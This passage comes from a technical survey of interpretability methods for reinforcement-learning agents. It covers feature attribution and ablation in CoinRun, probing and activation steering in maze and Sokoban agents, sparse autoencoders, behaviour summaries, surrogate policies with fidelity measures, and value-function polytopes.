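where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The integral averages the gradient while all the activations grow from zero to their actual size, and the attributions add up to F(a) − F(0). This avoids the problem that plain gradients had with Seaquest's oxygen bar. For a single activation with F(a) = a up to 0.5 and flat above that, the gradient at a = 0.75 is 0, but it is 1 for the first two thirds of the way from zero, so the attribution is 0.75 × ⅔ = 0.5, the full contribution. Since attributions can be negative, Hilton and colleagues separated the positive and negative parts before applying NMF.

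### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

The resulting tool colours the screen by feature and shows whether each one raises or lowers the value estimate. The agent failed about 1 level in 200, and Hilton and colleagues used the tool to examine some of these failures. In one, an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The network has no memory, so the agent drifted too far and hit the buzzsaw. They also found errors in the value estimate, which once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature.

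These were hand-picked examples, so the researchers also tested two features by removing them. If v is a feature's direction among the channels, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\|v\|^2}$$

removes that direction and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone. With v = (1, 0, 0), for example, the activations (4, 3, 2) become (0, 3, 2). They built this step into the weights of the next layer.

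Removing the buzzsaw feature should make the agent hit more buzzsaws without making it worse at anything else. If the network had no other way to detect buzzsaws, the agent should do as badly as the original agent does when the buzzsaws are invisible. These are the percentages of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
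|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Only the first prediction held. Removing the feature caused about 39% of the increase that invisible buzzsaws did, and repeating the procedure raised this to at most about 50% without harming other abilities. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

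The other edit was less selective than it appears, because failures from right-moving enemies rose from 12 levels to 97, too large a change to be chance. Hilton and colleagues note that enemies can turn around, so some of these enemies may have been moving left when the agent misjudged them.

### Do readable features need varied levels?

Hilton and colleagues suspected that they could read the features because CoinRun generates its levels at random. Their *diversity hypothesis* is that readable features tend to arise if, and only if, training is varied enough at the relevant level of abstraction. For example, CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the readable layer is the one that detects objects. An agent that sees only a few levels can memorize them, so it doesn't need features that work on other levels.

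They varied the number of training levels and trained two agents at each setting. Two researchers then judged whether each of eight features per agent consistently picked out the same objects and affected the value estimate in a sensible way.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

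These figures are averages of scores from two researchers who sometimes disagreed widely. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher scored the features at 52.5% and the other at 8.75%. The researchers did not know how many levels each agent had trained on, but they could guess from how smoothly its value estimate rose. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues themselves call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

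### Linear probes, and why a good one proves little

NMF finds patterns without the researcher specifying what to look for. With a *linear probe*, the researcher chooses a quantity and trains a linear model to predict it from the activations h. For a yes-or-no question, the probe learns weights w, calculates w·h and predicts yes if the result is above a threshold. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used this approach to look for human chess concepts in a game-playing network. It found many, on the stated assumption that a network represents a concept if a linear model can predict that concept from the network's activations.

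A probe may be able to read a concept from a network's activity even if the network does not use that concept. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a small network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, and the output copies the second unit. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit has no effect on the output.

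In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) propose removing information from a model's activations and measuring how its behaviour changes. They train a probe, remove its direction from the activations, train another probe on what remains, and continue until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions, since any large change to the activations might do damage.

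They tested this on BERT, a language model, by measuring how often it predicted the right word. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer, but removing this information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy at about 94%. Removing detailed part-of-speech information cut that accuracy from 94% to 12%, while the random control cut it to 56%, so BERT appears to use parts of speech.

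The control matters most for information about grammatical relations between words. Removing this information meant removing 738 directions, which cut accuracy to 7%. Removing 738 random directions cut accuracy to 12%, so nearly all of the drop could be general damage, but Elazar and colleagues count the result as evidence that BERT uses the information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) therefore tries methods meant to remove the target information more precisely.

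Removing information from a network tests whether the network needs it. To test whether the information is enough to produce a behaviour, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of the network into another.

### Steering an agent through a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, used both patching and direct edits on an agent trained to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner, and in new mazes the agent sometimes heads for that corner instead of the cheese. One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, or 32,768 numbers. Mini and colleagues viewed the channels as pictures and found 11 that were active where the cheese was.

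They then replaced the activations of these 11 channels with activations from other mazes. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behavior. They tested 200 mazes at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The agent's preferred action changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when it had the cheese in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's position, but also something else.

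Mini and colleagues also set a single activation in one of the channels to +5.5, and the agent often ignored the real cheese and walked to the corresponding part of the maze. They scored this edit by the average probability per step (a geometric mean) of following the direct path to the chosen square. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares with no cheese, the mean score was 0.647 for editing one channel and 0.695 for editing all 11. At 0.647 per step, the chance of walking a ten-step path without a detour is only about 1.3%. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they had not found.

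Another test used a "cheese vector", computed by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. These results make more sense if the vector signals that cheese is present than if it measures how strongly the agent wants cheese. Removing the signal would hide the cheese, while doubling it would add no new information. Steering an agent towards a place therefore does not show that we have found its goal, because we may only have changed where the network registers the cheese.

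A later study, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, found a different arrangement in an agent that has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order. In a test maze without locks, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key first 94% of the time. This layer marked places still to visit with negative activations, rather than having a separate channel for each key. These activations rose towards zero as the agent collected things, so adding a constant may have made the game look further along than it was. This agent trained on unlimited random levels, so varied training does not guarantee one readable channel per object.

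### Reading and changing plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several studies use an agent whose memory has three layers, which run three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, each laid out like the board. The agent has no built-in planning procedure, but it solves more levels when it gets extra time before its first move.

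Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict what will happen on each square. One probe uses only a square's 32 activations to predict whether the agent will later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the board itself, so they were not simply computing the answers from the layout. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually form routes from boxes to targets. The predictions became more accurate when Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps.

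To test whether the agent uses these routes, the researchers built levels that could be solved by a short route or a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels of each type, made from 25 designs in eight orientations, and compared the results with those from adding random vectors of similar size.

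| Success rate (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The probe vectors worked much better than random vectors in most cases. But random vectors often redirected the agent too, and their success varied widely from one set to the next, so the first layer's 56.2% success rate for boxes is weaker evidence than it looks.

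Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried similar edits on ordinary hard levels. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they made the smallest change that raises the probe's output to a chosen level α. For a probe with weights p, the new activations are

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)$$

With h = (3, 4), p = (2, 0) and α = 10, the probe outputs 6, so the edit changes h to (5, 4), which raises the output to 10.

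The probe for box directions scored 86.4 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Edits based on it changed the box's direction as intended 49.3% of the time. The probe for the agent's own direction scored 72.3, but edits based on it worked only 7.1% of the time. Some box edits failed because the new direction would have trapped the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues counted an edit as successful if any of the three other directions worked, the rates rose to 82.5% for the box and 20.7% for the agent. In most cases the agent found a better plan once the editing stopped.

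A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that individual channels already hold the plan, so the probes were unnecessary. For instance, one channel is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. The team identified 59 of these *path channels* among the network's 96 channels.

They tested this by erasing what a channel had stored from earlier steps while letting the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The groups differ in size, so they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the rate by 41.3%.

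Editing the channels for the agent's movement worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. For boxes, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%, a difference within the margin of error. The study's explanation for the probe's weaker performance is that a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The highest success rate, 99.7%, came from editing channels that hold only the next move. Those channels feed almost directly into the choice of action, so controlling the agent through them provides little evidence about planning.

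The network's weights also show how the plan develops. Some weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Others make channels for competing directions suppress each other. When the researchers cut the connections between two of these channels, two alternative routes stayed active at once. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 let an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level. The main patterns also appeared in four other trained networks.

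*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) builds on this work by varying the number of layers. Its best agent with memory had four layers and outperformed the best agent without memory, which had eight. The shallower agents appear to spread their planning over several moves.

### Sparse autoencoders

Path channels are unusually convenient, because in most networks a single channel mixes several things. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. It is a small extra network that turns the activations h into a longer list z, in which almost every number is zero, and then rebuilds h from z. A common training loss is

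$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt version and a larger λ leaves fewer entries of z active. NMF, as used on CoinRun, compresses 32 channels into a few features. A sparse autoencoder usually has more features than the layer has units, in the hope that each will have one meaning.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for strategic concepts in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used them on an agent that learns rules for putting shapes into buckets, and measured how often a concept was present when a given feature was active. It also trained the sparse features to predict the agent's action scores. This reduces the risk, also present with PCA, of keeping most of the variation in the agent's activity but losing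 the information behind its decisions.

A feature that matches a concept still needs the same test as a probe. For robot policies, the usual test is to hold the feature at a large value while the policy runs and see whether the policy's behaviour changes, as *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes.

In the key-collecting agent, sparse autoencoders with four times as many features as channels reconstructed the activations well enough to preserve the agent's performance, but they did not learn a separate feature for each key. Setting a single feature to different values could redirect the agent to different keys. Most of those values were above the 99.9th percentile of the feature's normal range, so the network would almost never produce them by itself.

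### How much one edit can establish

If an edit changes what an agent does, the edited activations have a causal effect on its actions in the states tested. To attribute that effect to one piece of information, we also need to know that other edits would not have the same effect. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) compares each edit with no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target.

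Even a precise edit may change behaviour in a way the network normally doesn't. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) points out that different edits can produce the same behaviour, so a steering vector can work without recreating an activation the model produces on its own. This is why the strongest result for the key-collecting agent used an ordinary activation value, zero. Setting activations to zero in three arms of a four-armed maze sent the agent to the remaining arm every time.

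A failed edit is also ambiguous. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied a language model moving through a grid. Probes could decode information about the state from the model's activations. Researchers replaced these activations with ones from a run where the agent or its goal was somewhere else. Replacing one layer at a time never changed the chosen action in 456 attempts, but replacing all the layers always did. The information was probably spread over many layers, so the unchanged layers compensated for any single replacement.

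Experiments can also identify which neurons an agent needs without showing what those neurons represent. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained game-playing agents on top of filters with fixed random weights. A small group of neurons was enough to play, and removing it reduced play to a random level in four games.

An edit that works in one state may fail in another. In the maze, steering became less effective the further the chosen square was from the usual path to the top right corner. Averaging over all squares hides this pattern, so Mini and colleagues also mapped the score for each square.

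## Summarizing behaviour as clips, graphs and simpler policies

Editing a network can show what causes a single action, but not what the agent does over a whole game. Watching the agent play does show this, but most of a game is uneventful and a rare mistake may take hours to appear. Researchers therefore summarize the agent's behaviour by picking out a few clips, drawing a graph of the situations it moves between, or fitting a simpler policy that mostly makes the same choices.

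### Choosing the clips

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose clips by how much is at stake. They score each state by the difference between its best and worst Q-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

A state with Q-values (10, 9, 2) scores 8, and one with (5, 4.9, 4.8) scores 0.2, so the first gets into the summary. But its two best actions are nearly tied, so the choice between them matters little and the agent only has to avoid the third.

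One very bad action is enough to produce a high score. If the second state had a fourth action worth −20, its score would rise from 0.2 to 25, although the choice among the other three would matter as little as before. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the score may make little sense when there are many actions, because agents never consider the worst one.

They tested the method on agents that play Ms. Pac-Man, with these settings:

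1. Run the agent for 50 games and score every state as it comes up.
2. Keep five clips. When a new state scores higher than the lowest-scoring clip, replace that clip.
3. Make each clip 40 states long, with 29 states before the important one and 10 after it.
4. After choosing a state, ignore the next 50 or so, so that clips do not overlap.

The last rule can leave out the most important moment. If a near miss that scores 8 comes 20 steps before a crash that scores 12, the algorithm picks the near miss, skips the crash and ends the clip 10 steps before it. Ranking the states after all the games have finished would avoid this.

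The five highest scores may also come from five nearly identical scenes. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, therefore compares each new state's score only with that of the most similar state already in the summary. Suppose the summary has a narrow escape from a ghost, scoring 8, and a power pellet, scoring 3. A second narrow escape scores 7.8. The first version would replace the pellet with it, while HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares it with the first escape and rejects it. This preserves variety already in the summary but does little to add more. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would still reject a completely new kind of scene that scores 5 if the most similar state in the summary scores 8.

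The clips showed the best of three agents luring ghosts and then eating them, which the opening scenes of its games did not show. Viewers also picked the stronger of two agents more accurately from these clips than from random ones.

The scores depend on the agent's own Q-values, however, so the clips can miss states that a poor agent misjudges. If it assigns about the same value to every move next to a ghost, that state scores close to 0, and the clips may leave out its death there. The clips also don't show how often anything happens. An agent that escapes from 90 ghosts in 100 and one that escapes from 10 in 100 could produce the same five clips.

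### Clips for a particular viewer

HIGHLIGHTS shows every viewer the same clips, regardless of what the viewer already knows. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein propose choosing demonstrations based on what the viewer currently believes (in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). They assume the viewer knows how the environment works but not what the agent is rewarded for.

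Working out rewards from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. The Bayesian version keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards, since many different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. The simulated viewer expects an agent with reward R to choose actions with probability

$$P(a|s,R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^R(s,a')}}$$

where a larger α means a more reliable agent. The method draws several possible rewards $R_i$ from the viewer's current beliefs and scores a demonstrated action by

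$$\frac{P(a|s,R^*)}{\text{average of } P(a|s,R_i)}$$

where R* is the true reward. If the true reward makes "left" 90% likely and the viewer expects it with a probability of only 30%, showing that move scores 3. If the viewer already expects it with a probability of 90%, it scores 1. The method then looks for a route through the environment with a high total score, so it may pass through dull states to reach a surprising one.

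In a small grid with three goals, the simulated viewer's beliefs moved closer to the true rewards. Choudhury and colleagues have not yet tested the method on people, who may not update their beliefs as the simulated viewer does. The method also teaches viewers the reward rather than the policy. A viewer who has learned that a robot gets points for reaching the door will expect it to get there, even if the trained robot often gets stuck on the carpet.

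### From clusters to a graph

Clips leave out how one situation leads to another. To show this, Zahavy and colleagues used their Atari agents' runs to build a graph they call a *semi-aggregated Markov decision process* (SAMDP). A *Markov decision process* (MDP) describes an environment by its states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. In a SAMDP, each node is a cluster of states and each arrow is a *skill*, a move from one cluster to another that can take many steps.

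1. Choose the features that describe each state, and cluster the states.
2. Replace each state in a run with its cluster. A run through A, A, A, B, B, A, A, C becomes A → B → A → C.
3. Count the moves. This run leaves A once for B and once for C, so each arrow gets a probability of one half.
4. Average the length and reward of each skill. Here, moving from A to B takes 3 steps and moving from A to C takes 2.
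5. Repeat with other clusterings and keep the graph that fits the runs best.

*Visualizing Dynamics* (2016) starts from a t-SNE map and clusters the states, taking their order into account. It ranks the candidate graphs by how probable they make the recorded runs, with a term that favours simpler graphs. It gives no quantitative results for the different ranking criteria. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (2016) argues that this kind of clustering works when moves between clusters are rare.

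Zahavy and colleagues treat the outcome of each skill as certain, so they read the probabilities on the arrows as the agent's policy over clusters. But if a ghost's random turn decides whether the agent ends up in B or C, those probabilities reflect randomness in the game rather than the agent's policy.

### Routes the agent never takes

An *abstract policy graph* groups states by what the policy does in them. Saulières lists nine works that use a graph as a surrogate policy, including one by Topin and Veloso from 2019. For example, the graph for a Mountain Car policy that always pushes in the direction of travel has two groups, "moving right, push right" and "moving left, push left", plus the goal.

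Suppose every run swings right, left, right, left and then right again to the top. Each run leaves the rightward group three times, twice for the leftward group and once for the goal, so those arrows get probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

The car never reaches the top on its first swing to the right, and it never needs more than three. If we read this graph as a Markov process, however, the car has a 1 in 3 chance of reaching the top on its first swing to the right and a (2/3)³, or about 30%, chance of needing more than three. Grouping has broken the *Markov property*, because what happens next depends on the car's speed, which the node leaves out. Zahavy and colleagues note that a SAMDP is also not necessarily Markovian.

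We can split the rightward group at a crossing speed of about 0.037, which is enough to get the car over the hill. Slow crossings then always lead back to the left and fast ones to the goal. The leftward group needs a similar split. Half of its exits lead to slow crossings and half to fast ones, so the graph still allows runs with two or four rightward swings.

A simple test is to split the exits from each node by where the agent came from. If the exits differ by more than chance, the node mixes situations that should be separate. In the first graph, for example, a car that has just started always leaves the rightward group for the leftward one, while a car that has come from the leftward group goes to the goal half the time. Matching exits are weaker evidence that a node is sound, because the agent's next move may still depend on where it was earlier.

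Graphs can also miss routes that the agent sometimes takes. A route that the agent takes on average once in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000 runs.

### Shapley values

Unlike a graph, a surrogate policy can play the game itself. Researchers usually build one by running the original agent, recording the action it chooses in each state, and fitting a small model to predict the action from the state. Of the 34 works on surrogates in Saulières' survey, 17 use decision trees.

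One recent line of work starts from *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the n features of a state, and the winnings are the policy's output. The share of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

where N is the set of all features and v(C) is the policy's output when only the features in C are known. To calculate v(C), one averages the output over the states the policy visits that match those features. The formula then averages how much feature i adds over every order in which the features could become known.

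Suppose a car pushes right with a probability of 0.5 on average, 0.9 given its velocity, 0.6 given its position, and 1 given both. Velocity adds 0.4 whether it comes first or second, so its share is 0.4. Position adds 0.1 either way. The shares add up to 0.5, the difference between the probability in this state and the average.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, worked out how to apply this idea to agents and judged earlier uses "incorrect or incomplete". The computation grows quickly with the number of features, since 16 features have 65,536 subsets. Beechey and Şimşek (2025) therefore offer a faster approximation in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*.

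A feature can get credit even if the policy ignores it. Suppose the policy uses only velocity, but position reveals velocity in every state it visits. Knowing either one then raises the output from 0.5 to 1, so each gets a share of 0.25. Yet moving the car to an unusual position would not change the policy's output.

### From SILVER to ReShap

*From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) uses Shapley values to build a surrogate policy, with a method later papers call SILVER. The method represents each state by a vector of its Shapley values and groups these vectors into as many clusters as there are actions. It then fits a straight line through states on the border between two clusters. The surrogate chooses between the two actions according to which side of the line a state falls on.

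They tested it on agents trained with DQN, PPO and A2C. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, all three surrogates got the maximum return of 500 over 10 episodes. In Mountain Car, the DQN surrogate did slightly worse than the original agent, and the other two did better than theirs. The DQN surrogate pushes left when 0.013x − v + 0.0033 is above 0, where x is the position and v the velocity. Near the valley floor, this is almost the same as pushing in the direction of travel.

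The other two formulas, for PPO and A2C, can't be the policies that produced the reported returns unless they use rescaled variables. The PPO formula pushes left when 0.35x − v − 0.3 is above 0. With x at most 0.5 and v at least −0.07, that expression is at most −0.055, so this surrogate would always push right and never get out of the valley. The A2C formula has the same problem.

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extended the method to two Atari games, using 16 features computed by the network. With more than two actions, a border state may lie near several clusters, so they labelled each border state with the original policy's action. Using one border state per pair of actions gave 36 training examples for the 9 actions of MsPacman and 153 for the 18 actions of RoadRunner, which is very little data for imitating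 a game-playing agent.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, November 2026) drops the border states and fits the surrogate to every state the agent visits, over 1,000 episodes in each Atari game. The fitting is now ordinary imitation, and the Shapley values only describe which features matter. The study compares decision trees with logistic regression, which gives each action a probability, and linear regression, which predicts the action's number. It adds LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with four actions. The table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original agent's.

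| Environment and agent | Tree | Logistic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

Linear regression fails because action numbers are only labels. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. If the data are evenly split between left and right, the prediction is 2, and the lander fires its main engine.

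The table leaves out A2C on the two Atari games because those agents never changed their action. The MsPacman agent chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, so a surrogate that always outputs action 8 matches it perfectly.

The trees do well in the Atari games but are harder to read than they look. A rule such as "feature 13 is at most 0.81" is hard to interpret because nobody knows what feature 13 stands for. The published diagrams also show only the top three levels of each tree, while the returns in the table come from the full trees. The LunarLander trees are easier to interpret because their features are physical quantities. One branch of the PPO tree fires the main engine when the craft is falling faster than 0.1 and is not turning anticlockwise by more than 0.02.

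### Measuring fidelity

ReShap measures *fidelity* as the percentage of states in which the surrogate and the original choose the same action. For the DQN agent on LunarLander, the tree matched the original in 78% of states and logistic regression in 73%, but logistic regression earned more than four times the tree's return. In the earlier Atari study, one surrogate with 82.9% fidelity played badly, while another with 54.7% outperformed its original.

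Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure. This makes sense for someone who wants a simple policy to use. But a surrogate that earns twice the original agent's return must be behaving differently, which is a warning sign for anyone trying to understand that agent.

A surrogate's measured fidelity depends first on which states are used to compare it with the original policy. These usually come from the original's own runs, but a single mistake can take the surrogate into states the original never visits, where the surrogate has had no training. A surrogate that agrees with the original 99% of the time, with independent errors, has only a 13% chance of getting through 200 steps without a disagreement. A fairer test also runs the surrogate and compares its action with the original's at each state it reaches.

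How the states are weighted matters just as much, because counting every recorded state equally gives the most weight to whatever the agent does most. If 99% of a car's time is motorway driving and 1% is emergency braking, a surrogate that never brakes can score 99%. The tree in PolicyExplainer has a similar score and could also miss rare actions. Reporting agreement separately for each action, and comparing the tree with a surrogate that always picks the most common action, would help to reveal this.

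One can also weight each disagreement by the value it loses. In the state with Q-values (10, 9, 2), choosing the second action loses 1 and choosing the third loses 8. In the state with (5, 4.9, 4.8), no mistake loses more than 0.2. A surrogate that loses 0.1 in 20% of states has 80% fidelity and an average loss of 0.02 per state. One that loses 8 in 1% of states has 99% fidelity, but its average loss is 0.08, four times as high.

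If we add up these costs along the surrogate's own runs, we get exactly how much lower its expected return is than the original's. With π for the original and π̂ for the surrogate, both choosing a single action in each state, the difference is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\sum_t \gamma^t\big[Q_\pi(s_t,\pi(s_t)) - Q_\pi(s_t,\hat\pi(s_t))\big]$$

Each term is the return lost through one disagreement. The equation requires the original policy's true Q-values, not a network's estimates, so the largest losses are worth measuring in the simulator. Gains can also offset losses, because a surrogate sometimes improves on the original.

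Changing how an average is weighted can't make it cover states that nobody sampled. Emergencies need their own test set, built by deliberately placing the agent in them. Even a proof that the tree never crashes wouldn't apply to the original network, which may choose a different action in a critical state.

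## Comparing many policies in a low-dimensional space

Checking a surrogate means comparing two policies, but training produces thousands, one after every update. To see which of them behave alike and what path training took, a researcher can plot each policy as a point on a map. For very small environments, we can draw this map exactly.

### Two states, and every policy on one page

In an environment with two states, a value function is a pair of numbers, V(1) and V(2), so we can plot it as a point. Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues (2019), in *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the value functions of 50,000 random policies for each of several two-state environments. They proved that for any finite number of states and actions, the value functions of all possible policies fill a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides. With two states it is a polygon, which may have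 dents or cross itself.

One of their environments shows how this happens. The discount factor is 0.9, and there are two actions, A and B:

- In state 1, A gives a reward of −0.45 and leads to state 2 with a probability of 0.3. B gives −0.1 and leads there with a probability of only 0.01.
- In state 2, both actions give 0.5. The agent stays there with a probability of 0.8 after A and 0.01 after B.

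Solving the Bellman equation for the four policies that never mix actions gives these points:

| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | V(1) | V(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.16 | 1.89 |
| B | A | −0.81 | 1.26 |
| B | B | −0.95 | −0.35 |
| A | B | −2.47 | −1.71 |

Joining each row's point to the next, and the last to the first, gives a bow tie, because two of the edges cross at about (−0.88, 0.46). In state 1, A gives a lower immediate reward than B but reaches state 2 sooner, which helps only if the agent then stays there. The edges cross where the agent chooses A in state 2 about 78% of the time. At that rate, A and B are equally good in state 1, so all policies with that rate map to the same point, whatever they do in state 1.

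In this example, the two policies at such a crossing must agree in state 2, because only one mixture of actions there gives the right value. Dadashi and colleagues, however, describe such a crossing as two policies that agree in neither state.

Later work describes the polytope without sampling policies. Each action in each state s defines a flat surface, made up of the points V at which V(s) equals the expected reward for that action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. *Geometric Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) shows that pieces of these surfaces make up the polytope's whole boundary, and *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) builds the polytope from such surfaces one state at a time. In the example, the surfaces are the four lines that contain the edges of the bow tie.

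### The line theorem

The edges are straight because of what Dadashi and colleagues call the *line theorem*. If we change a policy in only one state, its value function moves along a straight line, however many actions there are. One end of the line is at least as good as the other in every state.

The reason takes only a little algebra. Write $P_\pi$ for the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under π. When π′ differs from π only in s, the Bellman equations of the two policies differ only in the row for s. Subtracting one from the other gives

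$$V_{\pi'} - V_\pi = c\,(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} e_s$$

where c is a single number and $e_s$ is a list with 1 for state s and 0 for the rest. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} e_s$ lists, for each starting state, how many visits to s the agent will make, with later visits discounted. None of these numbers can be negative, so all the values rise together or fall together.

In the table, for example, moving from the last row to the first changes only the action in state 2. This raises V(2) by 3.60 and V(1) by 2.63, or 0.73 for every point that V(2) rises. V(1) rises less because an agent that starts in state 1 needs time to reach state 2.

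Mixing two policies that differ at two or more states can trace a curve on the map, and some values may rise and then fall along the way.

### Learning algorithms inside the shape

Dadashi and colleagues used this bow tie to watch standard algorithms learn, starting each from three different places.

*Value iteration* replaces each state's value with the highest return that any action would give, calculated from the current values. Its path left the polytope, so its intermediate values belonged to no policy. We can reproduce this by starting from the values of the policy that always chooses B. After two updates, the estimates are −0.942 for state 1 and 0.388 for state 2. With those estimates, A in state 1 would be worth −0.939 and B −0.936. Both are higher than −0.942, so no mixture of the two could give that value. We can test any table of values this way if we know the environment, because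 a policy's V(s) must lie between the values of the worst and best actions in s. A heatmap of V drawn partway through training may fail this test.

*Policy iteration* computes the exact values of the current policy, then switches every state to the action that looks best under those values. In this environment, it jumps from corner to corner. Starting from "always B", it reaches the best policy in two jumps.

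*Policy gradient* methods adjust the action probabilities a little at a time. In the plots, their steps bunched up near the edges of the polytope, where the policy almost always chooses the same action. Steps shrink there because the usual formula for turning parameters into probabilities scales each step by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of an action. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.01. The method eventually reached the best policy. Adding a bonus for keeping the actions random sped it up but left it at a slightly worse policy.

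The narrow middle of the bow tie did not seem to slow any of the algorithms down. These runs used exact updates in one tiny environment, so they illustrate known behaviour and provide little evidence about networks that learn from noisy samples.

### Even steps in policy, uneven steps in value

Another example from the same paper has one state that matters. The agent leaves it with probability μ, collects a reward of 1 and finishes. Otherwise it stays, gets nothing and tries again. Its value satisfies V = μ + (1 − μ)γV, so

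$$V = \frac{\mu}{1-\gamma(1-\mu)}$$

With γ = 0.9, V is 0 at μ = 0, 0.53 at μ = 0.1, 0.91 at μ = 0.5 and 1 at μ = 1. More than half of the increase in V occurs in the first tenth of the way from "never leave" to "always leave", and only 0.09 occurs in the last half.

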